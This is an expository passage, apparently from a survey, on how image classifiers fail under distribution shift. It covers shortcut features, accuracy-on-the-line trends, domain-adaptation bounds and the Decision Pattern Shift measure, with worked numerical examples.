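- The invariant feature Z matches the label with probability (1 + γ)/2 in every domain.
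- The shortcut feature S matches the label with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ differs between domains.

Both γ and ρ are correlations with the label. A value of 1 means the feature always matches the label, 0 means it matches half the time, and a negative value means it matches less than half the time. Whether S matches the label in a given example is independent of whether Z does.

The classifier predicts the label from the sign of a·Z + b·S, so the feature with the larger weight determines the prediction when the two disagree. Training uses logistic regression, which minimises a smooth substitute for the number of errors, plus a ridge penalty that keeps the weights small. Let ρ_train be the average correlation of S with the label across the training domains, and ρ_test its correlation in the domain where the classifier is used.

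**First theorem.** If Z always matches the label (γ = 1) and ρ_train lies between 0 and 1, then 0 < b < a.

The classifier gives the shortcut feature some weight, but Z always determines the prediction, so the error is zero in every domain, even one where S usually indicates the wrong label. The score is a + b when the features agree and a − b when they disagree, and the proof treats these cases separately. Z is right in both, so training makes both scores positive. Agreement is more common in the training data, so training makes a + b larger than a − b, and b is therefore positive. In a domain with negative ρ, this weight lowers the classifier's average confidence but causes no errors.

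**Second theorem.** If Z is sometimes wrong (γ < 1) and ρ_train > γ, the classifier always follows S. Its error in use is then (γ − ρ_test)/2 higher than that of a rule that always follows Z.

If ρ_train is positive but below γ, the classifier follows Z. The threshold is γ because the choice between Z and S affects the error only on examples where they disagree. In Li's numerical example, γ is 0.55 and ρ_train is 0.80, so Z gives the correct label 77.5% of the time and S does so 90% of the time. They disagree on 28% of the training examples, and S is correct on 72% of those. Following S gives a training error of 10%, compared with 22.5% for following Z.

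Li then tests the same classifier in two domains, with ρ_test at 0.70 and −0.30. The other rows below follow from the same formulas.

| Correlation of S in use | Error of the learned shortcut | Error of the invariant rule | Shift gap of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (as in training) | 10% | 22.5% | 0 points |
| 0.70 | 15% | 22.5% | 5 points |
| 0.55 | 22.5% | 22.5% | 12.5 points |
| 0.20 | 40% | 22.5% | 30 points |
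| −0.30 | 65% | 22.5% | 55 points |

At a correlation of 0.70, the classifier relies completely on a shortcut and does worse than it did in training, but still does better than the invariant rule. A developer who noticed the shift gap of 5 points and switched to the invariant rule would raise the error from 15% to 22.5%. At −0.30, the same classifier, with the same training, does worse than a coin toss.

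So an available shortcut, a learned shortcut and a failure are separate facts, and each needs its own evidence.

| Fact | What it concerns | Condition in the model when Z is sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut is available | Training data | ρ_train > 0 |
| The classifier has learned it | Learned rule | ρ_train > γ |
| It does worse in use than on ID data | Outcome | ρ_test < ρ_train |
| It does worse in use than the invariant rule | Outcome | ρ_test < γ |
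| It does worse in use than guessing | Outcome | ρ_test < 0 |

The last three rows assume that the classifier has learned the shortcut. They also show that "failure" needs a standard of comparison, since accuracy can fall below its in-distribution level even when no better rule was available.

Li also shows that if training picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer errors on n examples, it picks the shortcut with probability at least 1 − exp(−n(ρ_train − γ)²/8). In the numerical example, that is over 99% with only 600 examples. More data from the same domains would make training even more likely to pick the shortcut, because the shortcut does make fewer errors in those domains.

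### Limits of the two-feature model

Li presents the model as a way to separate ideas, and the simulations as checks on the theorems. The model has only two features, so the classifier must follow one or the other when they disagree. A real classifier can combine many features, and several moderately reliable ones could together outweigh a strong shortcut. The features' errors are also independent in the model, but in real photographs, fog might hide both the animal and the ground.

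The model has a single best pair of weights, so retraining always produces the same classifier. It can represent a structural failure like the one with the ink marks, but not the differences D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of BERT.

The first theorem could be falsely reassuring about real images. With γ = 1, Li's model has the same four kinds of example as Nagarajan and colleagues' smallest task, where the max-margin classifier also ignores the ground. Their experiments with digits show that a classifier can rely on a shortcut once examples vary within a class, even though the digits' shapes still identify every label.

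The threshold in the second theorem is also not a reliable guide for neural networks. Z and S are equally easy to use in Li's model, so the threshold doesn't depend on simplicity. In the dataset of Shah and colleagues where the simplest feature allowed 95% accuracy and the others 100%, the corresponding correlations are 0.90 and 1. A classifier that behaved as Li's theorems predict would have relied on a more complex feature, but the networks relied on the simplest one.

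## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy under shift?

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared ID and OOD accuracy in more than 3,000 models. The two rose together across a wide range of shifts, often so regularly that the models lay almost on a straight line. If shortcuts often caused failures, the models with the best ID scores might have done worst when the data changed, but the study mostly found the opposite.

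### How the plots work

Miller and colleagues trained many models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on the same data. They tested each model on fresh ID data and on a shifted test set, then plotted it as a point with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical.

Both axes use the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The transform turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. It stretches the scale near 100%, so the step from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is about ten times as long as the step from 50% to 51%.

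Suppose a set of cow-and-camel classifiers follows the line probit(OOD) = probit(ID) − 0.61.

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy on the line | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 59% | 21 points |
| 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| 99% | 96% | 3 points |

The relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift is linear on the probit scale and curved when plotted as percentages. Models can fall exactly on the line and still be much less accurate under shift, because the line describes how models compare with each other.

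The next table gives R² for some of the real plots. R² is the share of the variation in (transformed) OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
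| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | Not given | 0.44 |

Miller and colleagues count both wildlife results among the precise trends, though an R² of 0.536 is low for that description. They found no precise trend on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital.

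Where models fell close to a line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under shift, ordinary tuning didn't move them off it. On CIFAR-10.2, for example, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of in-distribution training data only moved it along the line.

The probit scale may have no special significance. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) fitted a straight line to the accuracies of 66 ImageNet models, expressed as plain percentages, and got an R² of 0.988. Two joined line segments gave 0.997, almost the same as the probit fit.

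### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which the line can be derived. Two equally common classes are round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ.

Take a linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1. Its ID accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so its probit-transformed ID accuracy is just θ·μ/σ. After the shift this becomes

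(α/γ) · (θ·μ/σ) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ)

The first term is the old value times a constant, which gives a straight line with slope α/γ. The second term is the deviation from that line, and it is small because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ. If β/γσ is 1, the deviation is, with at least 95% probability, at most 0.27 in 100 dimensions and 0.027 in 10,000.

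The derivation holds only if Δ is independent of the classifier. An adversary who knew θ could choose a shift directly opposite to it, and the linear relationship would no longer hold. The relationship can also fail if the clouds are stretched in some directions and the shift adds equal noise in all of them, which may be why Gaussian noise is an exception. When the team instead added noise with the same correlations as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

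### Effective robustness

A model's effective robustness is its OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy. Researchers fit the line to models trained only on the ID data.

On the invented line above, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should reach 75% on the shifted data. If a pretrained classifier with 90% ID accuracy reaches 82%, its effective robustness is 7 percentage points. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy and 85% accuracy on the shifted data has an effective robustness of zero, yet it makes fewer mistakes than the pretrained one on both kinds of data. Effective robustness therefore measures whether a method improves accuracy on shifted data by more than a higher ID accuracy would predict, and is a poor guide to which model to use.

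Pretraining did not always change how accuracy on familiar data related to accuracy under shift. Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or satellite images did better on both the familiar and shifted test sets, but stayed on the line relating the two accuracies for models trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different line. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 with no CIFAR-10 training also left the usual line. Their accuracy was closer to equal on the original and rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets, though still lower on the rebuilt one. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from fitting the original distribution and part from the new images being harder for current methods.

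High effective robustness can also reflect what was in the training data. The CLIP model retrained without close matches to the test images scored 44% on sketches, about 30 points above the 14% or so that the line for ImageNet models predicts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later showed that much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings depends on having drawings in its training data.

### Shifts without a rising line

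Other researchers soon found more exceptions. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) includes probit plots for several standard benchmarks, and the points in these plots don't necessarily fall on a line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) compares accuracy on different subpopulations. After the probit transform, the relation was linear for datasets without spurious correlations but still curved for datasets with them.

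In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) reported cases in which models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. They found this on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. Wenzel and colleagues had found flat and scattered patterns in an earlier large study, but no such trade-off.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models. This kind of correlation depends on which models are compared as well as on the two datasets, and Teney and colleagues compared a more varied set. If every model in a plot relies on the same shortcut to the same degree, the plot can't show how models that rely on it less would perform.

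### Noisy labels and nuisance features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, worked out one way for the relation to turn negative. In their theorem, a linear classifier adds up weighted features and answers according to the sign of the total, its score. A few signal features are enough to identify every label. The others are nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, and the shift adds a random amount to these and leaves the signal alone. The theorem has three conditions:

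- The classifier uses m nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size.
- On average the shift pushes against these weights, by at least γ per unit of weight.
- Inputs that the classifier labels positive have scores of at most C, which is smaller than τγm.

The shift then makes the score of such an input zero or negative with a probability of at least

1 − exp( −m(τγ − C/m)² / 2σ²M² )

where σ bounds how much the shift to each feature varies around its average. The average push adds up to at least τγm, which is more than the score it has to overcome.

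Suppose every nuisance weight has size 0.1, γ is 0.25, σ is 0.5 and C is 1.5. With 50 nuisance features, the push is only 1.25 and the theorem gives no guarantee. With 100, the push is 2.5 and at least 86% of shifted copies change sign, and with 200, more than 99.99% do.

A classifier that fits every training label has to use many nuisance features to memorise the wrong labels, because the signal can't account for them. On fresh ID data, the nuisance features vary around zero and their effects partly cancel. A larger training set improves the model's use of the signal but also contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of the labels flipped, more training data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

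A serious limitation of the simulation is that Sanyal and colleagues chose the shift after training each classifier and pointed it against the sign of every nuisance weight, much like the adversary in Miller and colleagues' model. When they turned the shift away from this direction, the correlation stayed negative up to an angle of about 45 degrees and became more positive towards 90. A random direction in 299 dimensions is nearly always close to 90 degrees from the chosen one, so wrong labels alone would seldom make the correlation negative.

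In real data, the direction of the shift could come from a spurious correlation. If a model counts grass as evidence for "cow", that weight lowers its accuracy in a region where camels stand on grass. Experiments on images are consistent with this. Sanyal and colleagues trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which 90% of the examples followed an artificial link between region and class, and tested them on images from later years. With clean labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. With a label noise rate of 50%, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose among networks that fitted every training label. Among networks that did not fit every label, for example because training ended early, the relation was still positive but weaker. With noisy labels and no artificial link, the correlation was close to zero.

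A noise rate of 50% is very high, and in a second experiment, on coloured digits, the correlation stayed positive when the noise was low. The first experiment shows that the correlation can reverse with real images, but not that this is common at ordinary noise levels.

### Does a rising line make a benchmark a bad test?

Accuracy under shift might rise with accuracy on familiar data because shortcuts rarely do harm, or because the test data leave the shortcuts intact. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*

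Li's two-feature model shows how this can happen. The shortcut rule has a higher ID accuracy than the invariant rule, and it remains more accurate when the shortcut's correlation with the label falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The invariant rule becomes more accurate only once the correlation drops below 0.55. A benchmark that lowered the correlation only to 0.70 would show OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy, even though the leading model relies entirely on a shortcut.

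Salaudeen and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features, and showed that the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift disappears when these conditions hold. They audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still showed the linear relationship. *Spawrious* (2023) had made the related point that the test images in the WILDS satellite dataset come from later years but do not reverse the spurious correlations in the training data.

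Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to show how high accuracy on familiar data can mislead. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well at any hospital whose images also come mainly from treated patients, but would miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

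Stanford HAI relays advice to prefer benchmarks on which accuracy under shift does not rise with accuracy on familiar data, but the absence of this trend is weak evidence of a good test. A shift that exposes shortcuts removes the trend, but other shifts can too. Gaussian noise weakened it on CIFAR-10 without reversing any obvious spurious correlation. Testing for shortcuts still requires checking which correlations the test data change. When a benchmark does show the trend, the trend is accurate information for a developer whose customers resemble the benchmark, because a model's shortcuts will mostly keep working for those customers.

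### Reversals hidden by averaging

Across classifiers, accuracy on a whole shifted test set can also rise with in-distribution (ID) accuracy while accuracy on part of the set falls. Suppose classifier A has 90% ID accuracy and classifier B has 95%. A customer's test set is 60% night photographs and 40% day photographs.

| Classifier | Night | Day | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 74.0% |
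| B | 62% | 95% | 75.2% |

B is better overall but worse on most of the photographs.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for such subsets in standard benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same ID data and a record of which OOD examples each model classifies correctly. It gives each OOD example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to minimise the correlation between ID accuracy and weighted OOD accuracy, with a penalty that keeps the total weight near the chosen subset size. The team measured the final correlation on models not used in the selection.

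The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest subset with a reversal | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS (objects in four photograph collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
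| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

The threshold is lenient, since a correlation of −0.3 means that ID accuracy accounts for only 9% of the variation in accuracy on the subset. Some reversals were much stronger. For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. For Terra Incognita, it fell from 0.89 to −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 photographs, which included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images. The excluded photographs looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

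Random subsets kept the positive correlation, so small samples don't explain the reversals. Difficulty alone doesn't explain them either, because the correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong. For the X-rays, the reversal also persisted when the models used for selection and for testing came from different network families, although its strength changed.

Whether spurious correlations cause the reversals is less certain. Salaudeen and colleagues selected the subsets by how models performed on them, without identifying a feature that misled the better models. The X-ray subset differed from the full set in sex, race and some medical conditions, but the reported differences are modest. One category of pleural (lung-lining) conditions, for example, made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. Automated attempts to describe the image subsets gave inconsistent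 results. Concept shift could produce a similar pattern. If a hospital labelled borderline X-rays by a different rule, models that had learned the original rule best would disagree with its labels most.

The preprint describes the positive correlation as "often" an artifact of averaging, while the NeurIPS version says only that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better. The reversals also did not appear in vision-language models that were not trained on the task. Their accuracies on the ID data and the selected subsets correlated at 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness, because both sets may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

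A correlation can be spurious even if it holds across a whole test set. For example, a link between occupation and gender may hold in both the training and test data. A model that relies on it will score well on average but make mistakes on people who don't fit the pattern.

### Choosing a model

Where ID and OOD accuracy follow a line, a developer can choose the model with the best ID score and expect it to do best on the shifted data too. To predict how accurate it will be on that data, she still needs labelled examples from the setting where the model will be used, or some substitute for them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found a possible substitute in the rate at which two networks give the same answer. Measuring this rate requires no labels, and ID and OOD agreement also follow a line whenever ID and OOD accuracy do. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods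 of predicting OOD accuracy and found that they worked on artificial corruptions but performed poorly on varied natural shifts.

Where the relation reverses, choosing by ID accuracy selects the wrong model, and further tuning on ID data makes the choice worse. The models can't be ranked on a single scale of quality because their order depends on the data. In the night and day example, A is more accurate than B once night photographs make up more than about 65% of the total. A customer whose photographs are 70% night ones would get 73.0% accuracy from A and 71.9% from B, even though B scored higher on both the ID test and the shifted one.

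## Can these failures be placed on one continuum?

Even if models can't be ranked on a single scale of quality, Deng and colleagues argue that failures can be ranked on a single scale of severity. They place in-distribution degradation, domain shift, OOD error and shortcut learning on a continuous trajectory, along which a model's way of reaching its answers drifts further from what it learned in training. Whether they are right depends on what the scale measures, which could be the accuracy a model loses, the distance between the training data and the data in use, or the amount of change inside the model.

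### Lost accuracy

Lost accuracy is the easiest scale to apply, because a developer with labelled data can compute it for any failure. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, the drop in accuracy ranged from under 3 points on some CIFAR-10 classes to about 70 points on images with altered contrast.

These numbers rank the experiments, but they don't give each type of failure its own place on the scale. Li's shortcut classifier had a shift gap of anywhere from 0 to 55 points, depending only on how well the shortcut worked in the new domain, so shortcut learning could appear almost anywhere on the scale.

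The order also depends on how we measure the drop in accuracy. Drops from 99% to 89% and from 60% to 50% are both 10 points, but the first multiplies the number of errors by 11 and the second by 1.25. On the probit scale, the first drop is about four times as large as the second.

### The Ben-David bound

A scale based on distance would rank failures by how far the data in use are from the training data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known theorem linking such a distance to error. They call the training domain the source and the domain in use the target. For two classes and any rule h in a chosen family of rules,

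target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ · d + λ

- **Source error** is the error of h on fresh data from the training distribution.
- **The divergence, d,** measures how differently the rules in the family behave in the two domains. Take any two rules and find how often they disagree in each domain. Half of d is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of rules.
- **The joint error, λ,** belongs to the best joint rule, which is the rule in the family with the lowest sum of source error and target error. λ is that sum.

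The proof takes three steps. Wherever h is wrong in the target domain, either the best joint rule is also wrong or the two rules disagree. They disagree at a rate at most ½ · d higher in the target than in the source. Wherever they disagree in the source, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Together, these steps show that the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½ · d plus λ, the sum of the best joint rule's errors in the two domains.

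A developer can estimate d without labels for the animals by mixing photographs from both domains and training a second classifier to tell which domain each came from. The more accurate the best such classifier is, the larger the divergence. The second classifier must come from a particular family of rules, each of which identifies where two of the original rules disagree.

With finite samples, the bound must include an allowance for sampling error. For linear rules with nine features and an offset, a fairly simple family, the allowance at 95% confidence is 57 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled examples from each domain and about 7 points with a million. Estimating λ is even harder because it requires labels from the target domain.

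### Equal distances can do unequal harm

Suppose the family contains only two rules, one that uses the animal's shape and one that uses the ground. Shape identifies every animal, so λ is zero. In the source, 8% of animals stand on the unusual ground, so the rules disagree on 8% of photographs. In the target they disagree on 25%, so half the divergence is 17 points.

| Rule | Source error | ½ · d | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
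|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 8% | 17 points | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Shape | 0% | 17 points | 0 | 17% | 0% |

The divergence is the same for both rules because it depends on the two domains and the whole family of rules, but the ground rule loses all 17 points and the shape rule loses none. The bound is correct in both cases because it gives only the maximum number of points a rule can lose.

Accuracy can also fall a lot over a small distance if λ is large. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have the label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have the label 1. A rule that answers 1 only for inputs between −½ and 1½ is perfect in both domains.

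Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input leaves both sets spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every measure of distance between them is zero. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any rule therefore misclassifies each number in exactly one of the domains, so its two error rates add up to 100%, which means that removing the distance has raised λ from 0 to 1.

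This matters because many methods train networks to make the features of two domains similar. Suppose half of the source animals are cows but 90% of the target animals are. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier must predict "cow" equally often in both, so its error rates on the source and target must add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. When they applied such a method to digit datasets, accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

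Assuming covariate shift does not guarantee that a model will generalise to the target domain. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben David, Lu and colleagues studied which assumptions would allow a model to learn a target task from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that covariate shift is not enough when combined with either a small divergence between the domains or a small λ, the lowest combined source and target error of any classifier in the family being considered. In either case, the learned classifier can have an error above 50% with a probability above 50%. A small divergence is not enough because the labelling rule, though the same in both domains, may be too complex to belong to the family, so λ can still be large.

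### Distance and harm in experiments

The same mismatch appears in real data. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They used two standard distances to measure how far the network's features for the corrupted images were from its features for the training images.

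| Distance measure | Distance of two test sets | Accuracy on the same two sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 223.36 and 224.04 | 61.06% and 46.99% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 87.63 and 88.35 | 66.53% and 47.73% |

These examples show that test sets at almost the same distance can differ by 14 to 19 points in accuracy. Because the examples were chosen, they don't show how poor the two measures are on average. Xie and colleagues predicted accuracy better without using the training data. They grouped the test images by the network's predictions and measured how far apart the groups were in its feature space. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this score accounted for about 97% of the variation in accuracy.

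*The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022), a study of programs that analyse how the parts of a text relate, gives a reason for such mismatches. Researchers designed most of these statistics to detect differences between sets of features, and had no theoretical grounds for expecting them to track error.

The most recent test, *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026), studied Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two general-purpose models that forecast a series of numbers from its recent history. It used three road-traffic datasets and compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with quieter ones, and one group of sensors with another. Its main measure of distance, Wasserstein-1, is the average amount readings must move to turn one distribution into the other.

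In seven of the nine comparisons, the forecasts were as good or better after the shift. Error fell by as much as 54.7% in one collection. The largest increase in error, up to 29%, came on weekends in a collection from San Diego. The weekend shift was the smallest of the three in that collection by distance, measuring 49.7 with all sensors pooled, against 68.3 and 140.8 for the other two.

Part of the explanation is how the models scale their data. Each model subtracts the mean of its recent readings, divides by their standard deviation, makes its forecast, and then reverses the subtraction and division. If every reading rises by b, the forecast also rises by b, so the error stays the same however far the new readings are from the old ones. Bishi and colleagues confirmed this on the released models, with small rounding errors.

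This result covers only forecasters that rescale their inputs in this way. Quiet hours are also easier to forecast than busy ones, so a fall in error needn't mean the model coped well with change. Bishi and colleagues did not train either model on the weekday data they call in-distribution, so they compared two conditions of use rather than training conditions with conditions of use. They also cite an earlier study that found a correlation above 0.60 between distance and error across whole datasets. Distance may therefore be a rough guide to error when datasets differ a lot, but a poor one across the conditions in which a single model is used.

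Some researchers have tried to detect harm directly. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for models that classify rows of a table. It briefly retrains the end of the model to contradict the model's original answers on new data while staying accurate on a few labelled in-distribution examples. If the model can easily do both, its original answers were probably unreliable, and the monitor raises an alarm. The strength of this signal tracked how much harm a shift did, not how large the shift was. This finding is experimental. The theorem behind the monitor covers only extreme shifts, and none of the ten benchmarks that Nguyen and colleagues checked met its condition.

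### Decision Pattern Shift

Decision Pattern Shift (DPS), a measure proposed by Deng and colleagues, is based on how the model reaches its answer. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers consist of channels. Each channel produces a grid of numbers, called activations, that show how strongly one learned visual pattern appears in each part of the image. The network uses the activations to compute a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

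For class c, the contribution of channel k is

p_k = w_k · (average activation of channel k)

where w_k is the average amount by which the logit for c would rise if the channel's activations rose slightly. Listing the contributions of all channels gives a vector, p, which Deng and colleagues call the decision pattern. They compare it with the average pattern for the same class in training, p̄:

DPS = 1 − cos(p, p̄)

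The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A DPS of zero means the channels contributed in their usual proportions.

Here is an invented network with three channels, which respond to horns, grass and sand. (Real channels seldom have such clear meanings.)

| Photograph of a cow | Horns | Grass | Sand | Sum | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training photograph | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
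| Faint cow on faint grass | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Cow on sand | 3 | 0 | −4 | −1 | 0.64 |
| Close-up of horns | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.40 |

The sum is roughly the logit for "cow". The cow on sand has a high DPS and a low logit, as expected from the theory. The faint cow has half the usual logit but a DPS of zero, because the cosine ignores vector length. The close-up has a high DPS even though the network's confidence is as high as usual and better founded.

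In real networks, patterns were much more similar within a class, where cosine similarities were mostly above 0.9, than between classes. Deng and colleagues compared the DPS of each test image with its generalisation gap, which they define as the loss on that image minus the average training loss for its class. They tested ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet networks on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and 50 classes of ImageNet. The correlation was at least 0.78 in every case, and averages over classes and over whole datasets also followed a straight line.

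### How much of the correlation is built in?

DPS needs the true label of each test image because it uses the contributions to the correct class. A developer who has those labels can count the errors directly. Deng and colleagues suggest that DPS could in future give early warning of failures, but for unlabelled images it would need a substitute for the true label, such as the model's own answer.

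The vector's entries also sum to approximately the logit of the correct class, and the loss depends heavily on that logit, so we should expect some correlation between DPS and loss because of how DPS is built. The faint cow and the close-up show that this correlation is not guaranteed, so measuring it is still informative.

Deng and colleagues use this link to explain the straight line by approximating the loss near the average training logit. The approximation is accurate only close to that average. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 99% at its average logit, and the other logits stay fixed. Lowering the logit by 2 from its average adds only 0.06 to the loss, but lowering it from 8 below average to 10 below adds about 2. The evidence for the straight line is therefore mainly experimental.

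In an appendix, Deng and colleagues repeated the test with plain activations, which don't involve the correct class, and found a similar overall correlation with the gap. This makes it less likely that the correlation comes only from using the true label, but it also means that decision patterns aren't needed to get it. Deng and colleagues say the advantage of decision patterns is that harmless changes in activations have little effect on them. In one comparison, nearly 40% of the correctly classified images had a large change in activations but a small DPS.

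Finally, the measure relies on clean training labels. When 20% of the CIFAR-100 training labels were wrong, the correlation for one network fell from 0.930 to 0.855, and it fell further at 40%. Deng and colleagues list this as a limitation, because wrong labels blur the average pattern used as the reference.

### Do the five scenarios form a trajectory?

To compare types of failure, Deng and colleagues plotted the distribution of DPS across the images in each test set. They call this distribution the DPS spectrum. They used only VGG16 networks.

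| Scenario | Training data | Test data | Fall in accuracy | DPS spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal generalisation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 classes with a small gap | Under 3 points | Concentrated near zero |
| In-distribution degradation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 classes with a larger gap | Over 10 points | Somewhat higher |
| Domain shift | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with snow, blur or altered contrast | About 25, 50 and 70 points | Moves higher as accuracy falls |
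| OOD data | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Under 20 points | Close to the in-distribution case |
| Shortcut learning | Coloured digits | The same kind of digits, with colour no longer linked to the label | Not given | Several peaks, one of them near zero |

The first three rows form a sequence, but Deng and colleagues chose the three corruptions to represent mild, moderate and severe losses of accuracy. DPS rises as accuracy falls, so it should also rise across these test sets. The sequence confirms the correlation on another dataset, but it isn't separate evidence that the types of failure form a continuum.

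STL-10 does not fit the sequence if we expect OOD data to lie beyond domain shift. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a stable exception. The term "OOD" has no fixed place on the scale when it is used as a label for data.

Shortcut learning fits least well on a single continuum. Deng and colleagues attribute the peaks to the network having tied each colour to its own decision pattern, so that randomly coloured digits fell into groups. An average would hide this grouping, which is the most informative part of the result. If half the digits had a DPS of 0 and half had 0.8, the average would be the same as if every digit had 0.4, but the two models would be failing in different ways.

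The shortcut may not have caused the peaks. This was the only scenario with digits, which vary less than photographs and came in a limited set of colours. Any test set that mixes distinct groups, such as day and night photographs, might also produce several peaks. It would be fairer to train the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without a shortcut added to some of the training images.

A deeper problem with placing shortcuts at the far end of the scale is that DPS compares each test image with the average training pattern, which already includes any shortcut the model relies on. In the invented network, grass contributes more to "cow" than horns do. As long as the cows in test images stand on grass, DPS stays near zero, just as it would in a model that had learned what cows look like. DPS can reveal a shortcut once the shortcut stops working, but a low DPS doesn't show that a model has none.

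Deng and colleagues have a better case on a looser reading of their claim. They describe a progression from alignment with the training patterns, through systematic drift, to a collapse into separate groups, and the last stage refers to the shape of the spectrum as well as its position. The spectrum is a whole distribution, so it can hold more information than a single number. On this reading, it provides a shared way to describe different failures, which is useful even if they don't lie along one line.

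### Markers that predict failure from familiar data

DPS measures a change after it has happened. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) instead look for warning signs in a model's response to ID data alone. They compare these signs to blood pressure and cholesterol, which doctors relied on to predict illness before they understood the mechanisms.

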